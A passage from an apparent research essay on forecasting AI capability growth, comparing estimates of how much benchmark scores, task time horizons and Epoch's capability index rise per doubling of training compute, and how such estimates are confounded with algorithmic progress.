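Small changes in setup also altered the results. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch changed which training dataset looked better. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA,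 scores followed a clean trend in one group's data but rose and fell in the other's, where the test had fewer answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in one group's data because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues relied on only two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may make these forecasts more reliable.

A curve that fits early training data well can still predict later scores badly, as Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) show in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of one 7-billion-parameter model and used them to predict its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. Averaged over ten benchmarks, a curve based on loss was off by 5.9 points and a sigmoid based on compute by 5.5, so predicting directly from compute improved the forecast only slightly.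 The loss-based forecast was within 0.1 points on ARC Easy but off by 13 on ARC Challenge. On HellaSwag it was off by 9 points, although the curve had explained more than 90% of the variation in the early data.

Patel and colleagues cut the average error to 2.4 points with a different predictor. They had the model read worked solutions and recorded token-level statistics, such as how often the next token was among the model's top guesses. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still get better at predicting the steps of its solution, and these statistics reflect that improvement. They tested only a single training run and leave open whether the same curves hold across model sizes.

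Hu and colleagues replaced formulas with a small neural network, which they trained on the histories of 144 training runs covering models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted later scores with an average error of 1.99 points. Logistic curves that convert loss to accuracy had an average error of 3.56 points, even with the true future loss as input. The logistic curves' error was about four times as high on model families outside the training data as on repeat runs of models included in it.

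On eight of ten standard benchmarks, a version of the network that saw only past scores beat one that also saw the average loss, so average loss added little to the record of past scores. These results don't provide a conversion factor, though, because the network needs data from the first part of a training run, which does not exist for a model several doublings in the future.

### Emergent abilities

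On some tasks, scores stay flat as models grow and then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concludes that nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. If this is right, then for some tasks the conversion factor measured on small models is zero and gives no information about the factor for large ones.

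Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes the argument, accuracy and exact match jump because they are all-or-nothing measures, while the underlying token probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the grader accepts only a perfect match. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time, independently, succeeds on 0.1% of questions. Its success rate rises to 11% at 80% per token, and to 60% at 95% per token.

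Critics of this argument doubt that the smooth metrics measure the ability in question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, 2024) points out that the probability of the correct option can rise without the model getting any better at telling it from the wrong ones. The paper makes a similar point about the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all its confidence in the same option averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions.

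According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), scores on modular arithmetic, French–English translation and two other tasks still rose sharply when answers could earn partial credit. Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that continuous metrics "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

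The dispute that matters for forecasting is about the second curve, from loss to accuracy. Both sides can accept that loss falls smoothly with compute, but they disagree about whether a smooth measure taken on small models can be used to predict where accuracy will start to climb. An ordinary sigmoid can produce an apparent jump. At 0.47 log-odds per doubling, a model needs about five doublings to go from 0.1% to 1%, a change that would hardly show on a 100-question test. The next ten doublings take it to 50%. Someone who saw only the first five would have no reason to expect that rise, even though every doubling adds the same amount to the log-odds.

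The format of a test can also move the threshold. Bhagia and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions by checking which answer text the model gave the highest probability, and even small models improved steadily on that measure. They report that the ability to answer the same questions by picking the letter of the right option emerges only once a model has several billion parameters. Flat scores among small models can therefore mean either that they lack the knowledge or that they cannot yet handle the format. A smooth metric helps a forecaster only in the second case, or when it tracks the missing skill itself.

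### Why models with equal loss can differ in ability

The two-step method assumes that loss captures everything that matters about a model. This holds surprisingly well if the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that models with equal pretraining loss had equal capabilities even when they differed in size, architecture, training settings and tokenizer. Capabilities differed at equal loss only when the pretraining data differed.

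Training data matter because loss is an average over very different kinds of text. Hu and colleagues point out that two models can have the same average loss but different distributions of loss across texts. For example, one may predict news articles well and proofs badly, while the other does the reverse. Krajewski and colleagues trained their main models on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and these models improved steadily on code and mathematics benchmarks as compute grew. When they trained similar models on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed the power law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance even as compute increased.

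A small amount of relevant data added near the end of pretraining can raise benchmark scores substantially. When Meta experimented with adding the GSM8K and MATH training problems at that stage, its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved by 24.0% on held-out GSM8K problems and 6.4% on held-out MATH problems. The effect on the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. Adding the data would therefore narrow the gap between the two models, and a forecaster who measured the return to scale afterwards would get a lower figure than one who measured it before.

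Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver, further weakens the link between loss and benchmark scores. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, by their loss on general web text. The rank correlation with scores on six hard benchmarks averaged 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. Statistics they computed from worked solutions reached 0.81. Loss on web text is a weak predictor here partly because post-training changes what a model is good at, so its fit to ordinary web pages no longer fairly summarizes its abilities.

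How much post-training raises scores depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues compared models straight from pretraining with the best post-trained models at the same compute. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies heavily on knowledge, the pretrained models already scored close to the best post-trained models. They scored far lower than those models on MATH Level 5 and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Some pretrained models also scored lower than others that had used less compute, whereas the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute.

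In mathematics, the best attainable score at each level of pretraining compute also kept rising over time. On four of the six benchmarks, by contrast, a curve fitted to one period's models described the next period's well, and the share of models above it was within 2 percentage points of the intended share. Zhang and colleagues put the best attainable score on MATH Level 5 at 54% for a model with 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining. A forecaster who had fitted the curve to the earliest models would have set that score too low, even with the correct compute and loss.

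## How much task length or index score does a doubling of compute buy?

The number of benchmark points that a doubling of compute adds depends on where a model is on the curve. The time horizon and the ECI have no ceiling, so a single conversion factor might hold over a much wider range for them. Researchers have estimated that factor in several ways, and their estimates, converted to common units, range from 0.44 to 0.90 doublings of time horizon per doubling of compute. Doubling the horizon therefore takes almost five times as much compute at the low end of that range and a little more than twice as much at the high end.

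Much of the spread in estimates comes from which models researchers compare. Some compare models of different sizes within one family, so that little besides compute varies. Others pool models from many developers and years, and usually get higher figures because the models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms.

### Time horizons within two families

Whitfill and colleagues used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built with much the same recipe. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and they advise giving those results less weight. They estimated the other time horizons from benchmark scores, using a method that METR's Thomas Kwa published in 2025. They left the smallest Qwen model out of the GPQA data because the next size up already scored close to chance.

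They then fitted one line to all 30 data points:

**log horizon = constant for each family and benchmark + slope × log compute**

The constants absorb any fixed advantage, such as a better recipe or a benchmark that yields longer horizons for every model. Only the slope is shared, and because both sides of the equation are logarithms, the slope is the horizon elasticity. It explained 90.6% of the variation left after fitting the constants (R² = 0.906). The thirty points are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each is one model's horizon on one benchmark, so the same model can appear several times. Whitfill and colleagues also stress that they have only two scale-ups.

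The points also levelled off a little at the top. Whitfill and colleagues suspected that the balance between parameters and data partly caused this. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text of about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 tokens per parameter for the 405-billion-parameter model and nearly 2,000 for the 8-billion one. The small model used far more compute than it needed to reach its loss. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues calculated each model's loss from the Chinchilla formula and replaced its actual compute with the least that could have reached that loss.

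The correction is large for Llama. From the smallest model to the largest, actual compute rises 51-fold, or 5.7 doublings, while adjusted compute rises by about 6.9 doublings under the original Chinchilla constants. Spreading the same gain in horizon over more doublings lowers the family's slope by almost a fifth. The adjusted points lie closer to a straight line, with an R² of 0.949, and the 0.454 in the running example comes from this fit. The replication's constants stretch the range to 8.1 doublings and would lower the slope by another seventh.

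The adjusted figure is the right one for most forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues think the frontier models in METR's data kept a steadier ratio of data to parameters than Llama 3.1 did, so a forecaster needs the return on compute with that ratio held fixed. Applying 0.454 to the raw compute of a family like Llama 3.1 would underestimate the gap between its members.

### Index scores within families

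Ho and colleagues, in the 2025 paper behind the ECI, estimated a slope for the index in its original units, before Epoch AI rescaled it. Their equation is

**capability = k × ln(compute) + b**

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and k is the gain in capability per e-fold of compute. An e-fold is a multiplication by 2.718, so a doubling is 0.693 e-folds. They estimated k separately for three generations of Llama, with four models in each, and got 0.18 for the first, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The average is 0.168, or 0.116 units per doubling.

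On the same scale, GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At the average k, that gap corresponds to nine doublings of effective compute, or about 500-fold. At Llama 2's k it corresponds to 190-fold, and at Llama 3.1's to more than 6,000-fold. The estimates therefore differ thirtyfold, even though the three model families come from a single developer.

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, would lower k by narrowing the performance gap between small and large models, but as far as they know Meta did not distil the smaller Llama 3.1 models. Late additions to the training data could have a similar effect, since Meta's experiment with mathematics problems helped its 8-billion-parameter model far more than its largest. Overtraining can't explain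 the low figure, because Ho and colleagues used actual compute, and widening the Llama 3.1 compute range by Whitfill and colleagues' method would lower k further, to about 0.10.

Including distilled models in the data again made it possible to add Qwen 2.5, which had a k of 0.15. The average k over the four families was then 0.1625, barely different from before.

To compare these numbers with the horizon elasticity, we need a link between capability and horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted one to METR's data:

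**horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)**

Doubling compute raises capability by k × ln 2, which raises the logarithm of the horizon by 3.69 × k × ln 2. Dividing by ln 2 converts that into doublings of the horizon, so the elasticity is 3.69 × k. The average k of 0.168 gives an elasticity of 0.62. The three Llama generations give 0.66, 0.74 and 0.44, in order, and Qwen 2.5 gives 0.55.

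Whitfill and colleagues used the last two families. These average 0.50 here, while they got 0.454 using different capability data and a correction that lowers the slope. So the two methods roughly agree when applied to the same models, and most of the gap between 0.454 and 0.62 comes from the two older Llama generations. Each of those generations has only four models, so it is hard to tell whether compute had a larger effect in them or the difference is noise.

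### Slopes across many families

Because few developers publish a family of models with known compute, Ho and colleagues also tried a regression on every model with a compute estimate. It gave a k of 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24), which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.81 (0.70 to 0.89). The interval is narrow because there are many models, but it covers only sampling error. Ho and colleagues warn that the estimate is biased upwards because newer models get more out of each FLOP.

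A 2025 forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plotted METR's 50% time horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It found that ten times the compute went with about five times the task length (10^0.694). The exponent, about 0.69, is the elasticity. The fit was loose (an R² of 0.73), and task length correlated more closely with release date than with compute. For instance, Qwen2 72B used roughly as much compute as GPT-3.5 but had a much longer horizon. The post's author therefore describes the result as the return on ten times the compute plus an unknown amount of algorithmic progress.

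With only OpenAI's GPT models in the plot, the gain fell to 3.2 times per tenfold increase in compute, an elasticity of 0.51. The fit was much better, but a line through only four points nearly always fits well. One commenter drew the line through GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and noted that two later reasoning models, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were above it. The GPT series is not a family in the sense used here, because OpenAI improved its methods between releases. If those improvements helped, compute alone accounts for less than the full 0.51.

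The highest figure comes from the most recent study, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Its regression of the ECI on the logarithm of compute, across models in Epoch AI's data, has a slope of roughly 6.5 points per e-fold, or 4.5 points per doubling. The paper describes a regression on compute alone, with no control for release date, so the slope also includes gains from algorithms that improved as compute grew.

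This slope also adds little to what Ho and colleagues had already found. Epoch AI fixed the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 ECI points. On the original scale, GPT-5 has 2.65, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 in its June 2024 version and 1.97 in its October version. One original unit is worth 24 or 29 ECI points, depending on which version is used. The pooled k of 0.22 becomes 5.2 or 6.5 points per e-fold, and Cunningham and colleagues report 6.5. Both regressions draw on Epoch AI's data, so I would count them as one piece of evidence.

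The within-family average of 0.168 comes to between 4.0 and 4.9 ECI points per e-fold, compared with the 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if compute and human labour stopped growing. In their calibration, this happens if one extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% at most. With the within-family slope, the threshold would be 20 to 25%, and the estimated gain would fall further short of it.

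### Standard deviations of human skill

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures capability against people. It estimates that once AI systems match the best human professionals, each further tenfold increase in effective compute would provide three times as many copies running at once, 1.25 times the speed, and an improvement in quality of about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. The improvement in quality is equivalent to 0.36 standard deviations per doubling.

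The number is a judgement based on a few comparisons. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT (the US law school admission test), 0.5 on the SAT, and 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-4 used 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute, so a gain of about one standard deviation is 0.7 to 1.0 per order of magnitude. In competitive programming and on AIME, a mathematics contest, OpenAI's models improved by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Redwood Research guesses that the increase from o1-preview to o1 was similar.

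Two less direct comparisons give higher returns. The correlation between brain size and IQ implies 2 to 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude, if brain size can stand in for training compute. The training curve of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, implies 2 to 4, but Redwood Research estimated that by eye from a single run. Redwood says the 1.2 estimate has "huge error bars".

I find the exam and contest results the most relevant of these, and they support a figure nearer 1. But they measure only quality, so they aren't evidence that the same tenfold increase would also provide the additional copies and speed.

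A gain of one standard deviation improves someone's rank by a larger factor near the top of a profession than in the middle. In a field of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 317,000th, and gaining another 1.2 standard deviations would move them to about 28,000th, an 11-fold improvement. For someone three standard deviations above the median, the same gain would move them from about 2,700th to 27th, a 100-fold improvement. Redwood Research also offers a simpler rule of a 20-fold improvement in rank per order of magnitude anywhere in the top quarter. It thinks this rule may be more accurate around the level of top humans but may underestimate progress beyond it. Go programs, for example, have moved further past the best players than this rule would predict.

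### The estimates in one unit

The table converts each estimate into doublings of time horizon per doubling of compute. The last column converts this to ECI points using Epoch AI's launch figure of 5 points per doubling of horizon, except in the row that starts from ECI points.

| Models compared | Reported return | Conversion | Horizon doublings per compute doubling | ECI points per compute doubling |
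|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, shared slope | Elasticity of 0.454 | None | 0.45 | 2.3 |
| Llama 1 | k = 0.18 | 3.69 × k | 0.66 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 | k = 0.20 | 3.69 × k | 0.74 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | k = 0.12 | 3.69 × k | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | k = 0.15 | 3.69 × k | 0.55 | 2.8 |
| Average of the three Llama families | k = 0.168 | 3.69 × k | 0.62 | 3.1 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 3.2× horizon per 10× compute | log₁₀ of the multiple | 0.51 | 2.5 |
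| All models in the forum post | 5× horizon per 10× compute | log₁₀ of the multiple | 0.69 | 3.5 |
| All models with compute estimates | k = 0.22 | 3.69 × k | 0.81 | 4.1 |
| All models, regression on the ECI | 6.5 points per e-fold | × 0.693, then ÷ 5 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| AI against human professionals | 1.2 standard deviations per 10× | ÷ 3.32 | No conversion (0.36 standard deviations) | No conversion |

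The last row is not converted to the common unit because a standard deviation of skill has no fixed equivalent in task length. An elasticity of 0.454 gives 1.5 horizon doublings per order of magnitude. Dividing that by 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude would make a standard deviation worth about 1.3 doublings, but this would assume that both estimates are right and so could not test either of them.

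Only the first six rows suit a forecast that tracks algorithmic efficiency separately, because the pooled rows would count better algorithms twice. Within those six, I would give most weight to the range from 0.45 to 0.6. It contains the only estimate that corrects for overtraining, and the same correction would lower the other figures wherever a developer trained models of several sizes on the same dataset.

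The choice of elasticity matters a great deal over long projections. If effective compute grows 100-fold, the horizon grows 8-fold at an elasticity of 0.454, 17-fold at 0.62 and 63-fold at 0.90.

### How far to trust the conversions

Capability scores predict METR time horizons reasonably well. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship to about 60% of the models that had a METR horizon, and it reached an R² of 0.85 on the rest. Predicting horizons from GPQA Diamond alone gave an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

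The slope of 3.69 is probably a little low for this purpose, because random error in the capability scores flattens any line that predicts horizons from them. If all the scatter came from this error, the true slope would be about 3.69 / 0.85, or 4.3, and the average elasticity for the Llama families would rise from 0.62 to 0.73. Some of the scatter must come from the horizons instead, so the true slope and elasticity should lie between the original and corrected figures.

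The 5-point rule is consistent with this link. A slope of 3.69 means one doubling of horizon takes 0.188 capability units, which is 4.5 or 5.5 ECI points depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used. Cunningham and colleagues' 4.5 points per doubling of compute could therefore equal 0.8 to 1.0 doublings of horizon.

Epoch AI presents the rule only as a rough correspondence at the time of the index's launch, and trends over time give some reason to doubt that it is fixed. It found that the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in the time horizon at about 10-fold a year, up from roughly 3-fold before 2024, while METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Dividing the ECI points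 gained per year by the number of horizon doublings per year gives the number of ECI points per doubling.

| Period | ECI points per year | Horizon doublings per year | ECI points per horizon doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning models | 6 | 1.6 (3-fold) | 3.8 |
| Since, using METR's 131 days | 14 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Since, using 10-fold growth | 14 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also suggests that a doubling of time horizon has come to be worth more ECI points, although the periods do not line up exactly. It dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. The two percentages would match if a doubling of horizon were always worth the same number of points, so the number of points per doubling must have grown by about a third (1.9 / 1.4). At the earlier rate of 3.8 points per doubling of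 horizon, the slope of 4.5 points per doubling of compute would be worth 1.2 doublings of horizon instead of 0.9.

Another concern with every row, including those that need no conversion, is that the slopes come from models that are weak by current standards. Ho and colleagues' formula gives GPT-4o, released in 2024, a horizon of seven minutes, and the Llama and Qwen models are mostly older or smaller. Forecasters apply the slope to horizons of days or months, where it would be too steep if Nguyen and Fithian are right about the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

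Better data at the frontier would help, but both compute and capability are becoming harder to measure. Developers now seldom disclose training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues list the compute of models released since 2024 among the figures they would most like companies to publish. METR replaced its task suite in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the new suite slightly changes the quantity being estimated, so the 3.69, which comes from the older data, may not carry over exactly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR already treats horizons above 16 hours as unreliable, so there is no good way to check a conversion in the range that matters most for current forecasts.

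### The new version of the index

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Barry replaced the ECI's fitting procedure with one that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets users compare models directly (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new version still infers each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the pattern of scores.

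The update makes the index a better measure but doesn't include a new estimate of how much scores rise with compute. Cunningham and colleagues published their slope of 6.5 points in September, seven weeks before the update, so it applies to the old version. A new regression could use the new uncertainty estimates, for instance by giving less weight to models with only a few scores.

The slope of a regression of the index on compute may depend on how the analyst treats perfect scores. On a logistic curve, a perfect score corresponds to infinite ability, so the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower cut-off, and the choice is arbitrary (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). A score of 99% is 4.6 in log-odds, and a score of 99.9% is 6.9. Perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, which also tend to have the most compute,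 so changing the cut-off could change the slope. Repeating the regression with several cut-offs would show by how much.

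## Can the effect of compute be separated from the effect of better algorithms?

Compute and algorithms improved together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In the running example, the time horizon of frontier models grew by 1.71 doublings a year while their training compute grew by 1.95. Capability growth equals the conversion factor times the sum of compute growth and algorithmic growth, which leaves a forecaster with one equation and two unknowns, the conversion factor and algorithmic growth. Many pairs of values fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind won't narrow them down, which economists call an identification problem.

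| Horizon elasticity | Algorithmic growth (doublings per year) | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.9 | 7.7× |
| 0.454 | 1.8 | 3.5× |
| 0.62 | 0.8 | 1.8× |
| 0.88 | 0 | None |

Every row reproduces METR's seven-month doubling time. Their forecasts differ only if the ratio between the growth rates of compute and algorithms changes. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at their current rate, the horizon would still double about once a year in the top row but would not grow in the bottom one.

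A past slowdown in compute growth could in principle separate the two effects. If algorithms advanced equally fast before and during the slowdown, the drop in horizon growth divided by the drop in compute growth would be the elasticity. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. But the time horizon has grown faster since 2023, so this calculation would give a negative elasticity. More likely, progress in algorithms, data and post-training sped up, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compute.

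### Why regressions give compute too much credit

A regression of capability on compute alone assigns the shared growth to compute. Suppose that, across the models in the sample, algorithmic efficiency rises by δ doublings for every doubling of compute. The regression then gives

**estimated factor = true factor × (1 + δ)**

This is omitted-variable bias. In the running example, δ is 1.83 / 1.95, or 0.94, so a regression on frontier models would give an elasticity of 0.88 when the true value is 0.454. The highest estimate so far, the 0.90 derived from the regression by Cunningham and colleagues, is about what one would get by attributing all of the capability gain to compute. The bias is smaller in a dataset with many small models released alongside large ones, because compute then varies for reasons unrelated to release date.

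One way to separate the two effects is to add release date to the regression, so that the date absorbs the gains from algorithms. Ho and colleagues tried this in their 2025 paper on the capability index and found that capability rose by 0.37 units a year at fixed compute, and that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell 20-fold a year (95% interval 7 to 40). Dividing 0.37 by ln 20 gives a k of about 0.12, equivalent to an elasticity of 0.46. This is very close to the 0.454 from model families, but the ends of the interval, 7 and 40, would give roughly 0.7 and 0.4.

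The estimate is imprecise because date and compute are closely correlated. If release date explains 80% of the variation in log compute, only the remaining 20% helps estimate k, and the standard error on k is more than double what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Ho and colleagues had the same problem in their 2024 study of pretraining. They compared about 90 versions of their equation, including some in which better algorithms change the scaling exponents over time. Those versions predicted held-out data nearly as well as the preferred one, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 compared with about 0.91.

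Adding the date also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given moment. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out what happens if they don't. In a simplified version with only training data D, the loss follows

**ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_year × t − β × ε**

where t is time and ε is a developer's algorithmic advantage over its contemporaries. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year / β. Nobody observes ε, and developers choose how much data to use after learning how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms also use more data, the regression overstates β and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less, the errors reverse.

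Whitfill finds both cases plausible. Developers who are skilled at data engineering tend to have large datasets, but a developer with a big algorithmic lead has less need to scale. In a simulation with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between ε and log data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers are assumed to differ, so only their direction is a firm result.

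Whitfill also notes that, in real data, experiments with fixed algorithms put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated 0.04. At face value, the published growth rate would be nine times too high, and efficiency would improve by about 12% a year instead of 2.7-fold. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, and much of the gap probably arises because the two exponents describe different quantities. The experimental exponent describes reducible loss, whereas the 2024 study's preferred equation has no irreducible term, so its exponent describes total loss. Under the constants of the Chinchilla replication, total loss falls with data at an exponent of about 0.05 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.014 at Gopher's budget, a range that includes 0.04. Leaving out the irreducible term should shrink β_year as well, so the ratio of β_year to β may hardly change. Ho and colleagues report that adding the term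 made no practical difference to their doubling times.

### What model families can and cannot fix

Comparing models within a family avoids most of this but leaves a very small sample. The family estimates come from Llama and Qwen models, all with open weights and released in 2024 or earlier. If closed developers' training recipes gain more from scale than Meta's did, the data would not show it. Whitfill and colleagues urge caution about applying their result to other models.

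Distillation can also undermine the comparison, because the usual compute figure for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Suppose two models in a family differ tenfold in compute, the true elasticity is 0.454, and distillation helps the smaller model as much as tripling its compute would. The effective gap is then 3.3-fold, and the measured elasticity falls to 0.24. In a sample that spans several years, the same omission makes algorithms appear to improve faster than they did.

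Developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so analysts can't reliably exclude distilled models. Ho and colleagues think even o3, a frontier model when OpenAI released it, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. In the Llama 3.1 family, uneven ratios of data to parameters bias the slope in the opposite direction from distillation, and correcting for them lowered it by almost a fifth.

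### Errors in the compute figures

Random errors in compute flatten the slope. They spread the data points sideways, so models that appear to differ greatly in compute differ less in reality, and the gap in capability between them looks small for the apparent gap in compute. If the errors are unrelated to true compute, the estimated slope shrinks to this share of its true value:

**share = V / (V + U)**

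V is the variance of true log compute, and U is the variance of the errors in log compute. Suppose one standard deviation is a factor of 10 for true compute and a factor of 3 for the errors. In base-10 logarithms, V is 1 and U is 0.477², or 0.228. The share V / (V + U) is then 1 / 1.228, so the estimated slope is about 81% of the true one.

| Typical error in compute | Slope kept if compute varies 10-fold | Slope kept if compute varies 3-fold |
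|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 92% | 72% |
| Factor of 3 | 81% | 50% |

Measurement error therefore biases the slope much more in a sample of recent frontier models, which all used broadly similar compute, than in one that runs from small models to large. Controlling for release date to reduce omitted-variable bias makes the bias from measurement error worse. If date explains 80% of the variation in compute, V falls from 1 to 0.2 while U stays the same, and the estimated slope shrinks to 47% of its true value. The 20-fold yearly rate from the regression with dates may be too high partly for this reason.

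Model families like Llama largely avoid the problem because Meta published their parameter and training token counts, from which anyone can calculate compute. For closed models, compute figures since 2024 are scarce and uncertain, as Cunningham and colleagues note, and they tend to cover only pretraining. Leaving out post-training matters little for most models, but it matters a good deal for some recent ones, such as xAI's Grok 4, which used a lot of compute in post-training. Because these omissions tend to understate the compute of the newest and strongest models, they make the slope across models steeper.

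### Algorithmic progress as a residual

With an estimate of the factor in hand, a forecaster can rearrange the growth equation to find the rate of algorithmic progress:

**algorithmic growth = capability growth / conversion factor − compute growth**

Any error in the factor carries over directly to this rate. Ho and colleagues did the calculation with k from each Llama family and, as a check, with the k from pooling all models. They looked at models that were at the frontier of capability when released.

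| Source of k | k | Capability gained per year at fixed compute | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

The efficiency gain is exp(gain at fixed compute / k), so a lower k raises it in two ways. Compute explains less of the observed progress, which leaves more to algorithms, and more compute is needed to match each unit of that progress. With the average k, the efficiency gain is 6-fold a year.

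Forecasters should take k and the algorithmic rate from the same row. The study found that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. With compute growing 3.9-fold a year, the Llama 2 row gives 0.20 × (ln 4 + ln 3.9), or 0.55, and the Llama 3.1 row gives 0.52. Combining the k from Llama 2 with the 20-fold algorithmic rate from Llama 3.1 would give 0.87, which overpredicts past progress by more than half.

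For the time horizon, the 95% interval around Whitfill and colleagues' 3.5-fold rate runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The upper end is so high because the calculation divides by the elasticity. If all the uncertainty were in the elasticity, the ends of the interval would correspond to elasticities of 0.59 and 0.24. A modest error in the elasticity has a large effect here too. If measurement error had shrunk a true elasticity of 0.454 to 81% of its value, the estimated rate would have been 6.4-fold instead of 3.5-fold.

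The choice of period matters just as much. Since 2023 the horizon has grown by 2.8 doublings a year. If compute kept growing 3.9-fold a year, an elasticity of 0.454 implies that efficiency improved 18-fold a year, and an elasticity of 0.62 implies about 6-fold. A single rate for 2019 to 2025 probably understates recent efficiency gains, unless the return to compute has risen.

### The published rates compared

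Most estimates that don't start from a conversion factor don't settle the question, because they measure something else. The best-known figure, about 3-fold a year, restates the eight-month halving time from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which leaves out post-training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gets about 3-fold, but it uses the price of running models. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, then restricts the data to open models and divides out the falling cost of hardware. A model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, so this match only weakly supports the 2024 figure.

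*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists these two figures alongside a 2025 guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reaches an overall estimate of 6.3-fold, but its estimates vary widely by test. Most methods gave 2.5- to 3.5-fold for text prediction, MMLU and GPQA, while the figures for mathematics and coding appeared to exceed 10-fold. A single rate of algorithmic progress may not fit every measure of capability, even if compute grows at the same rate for all of them.

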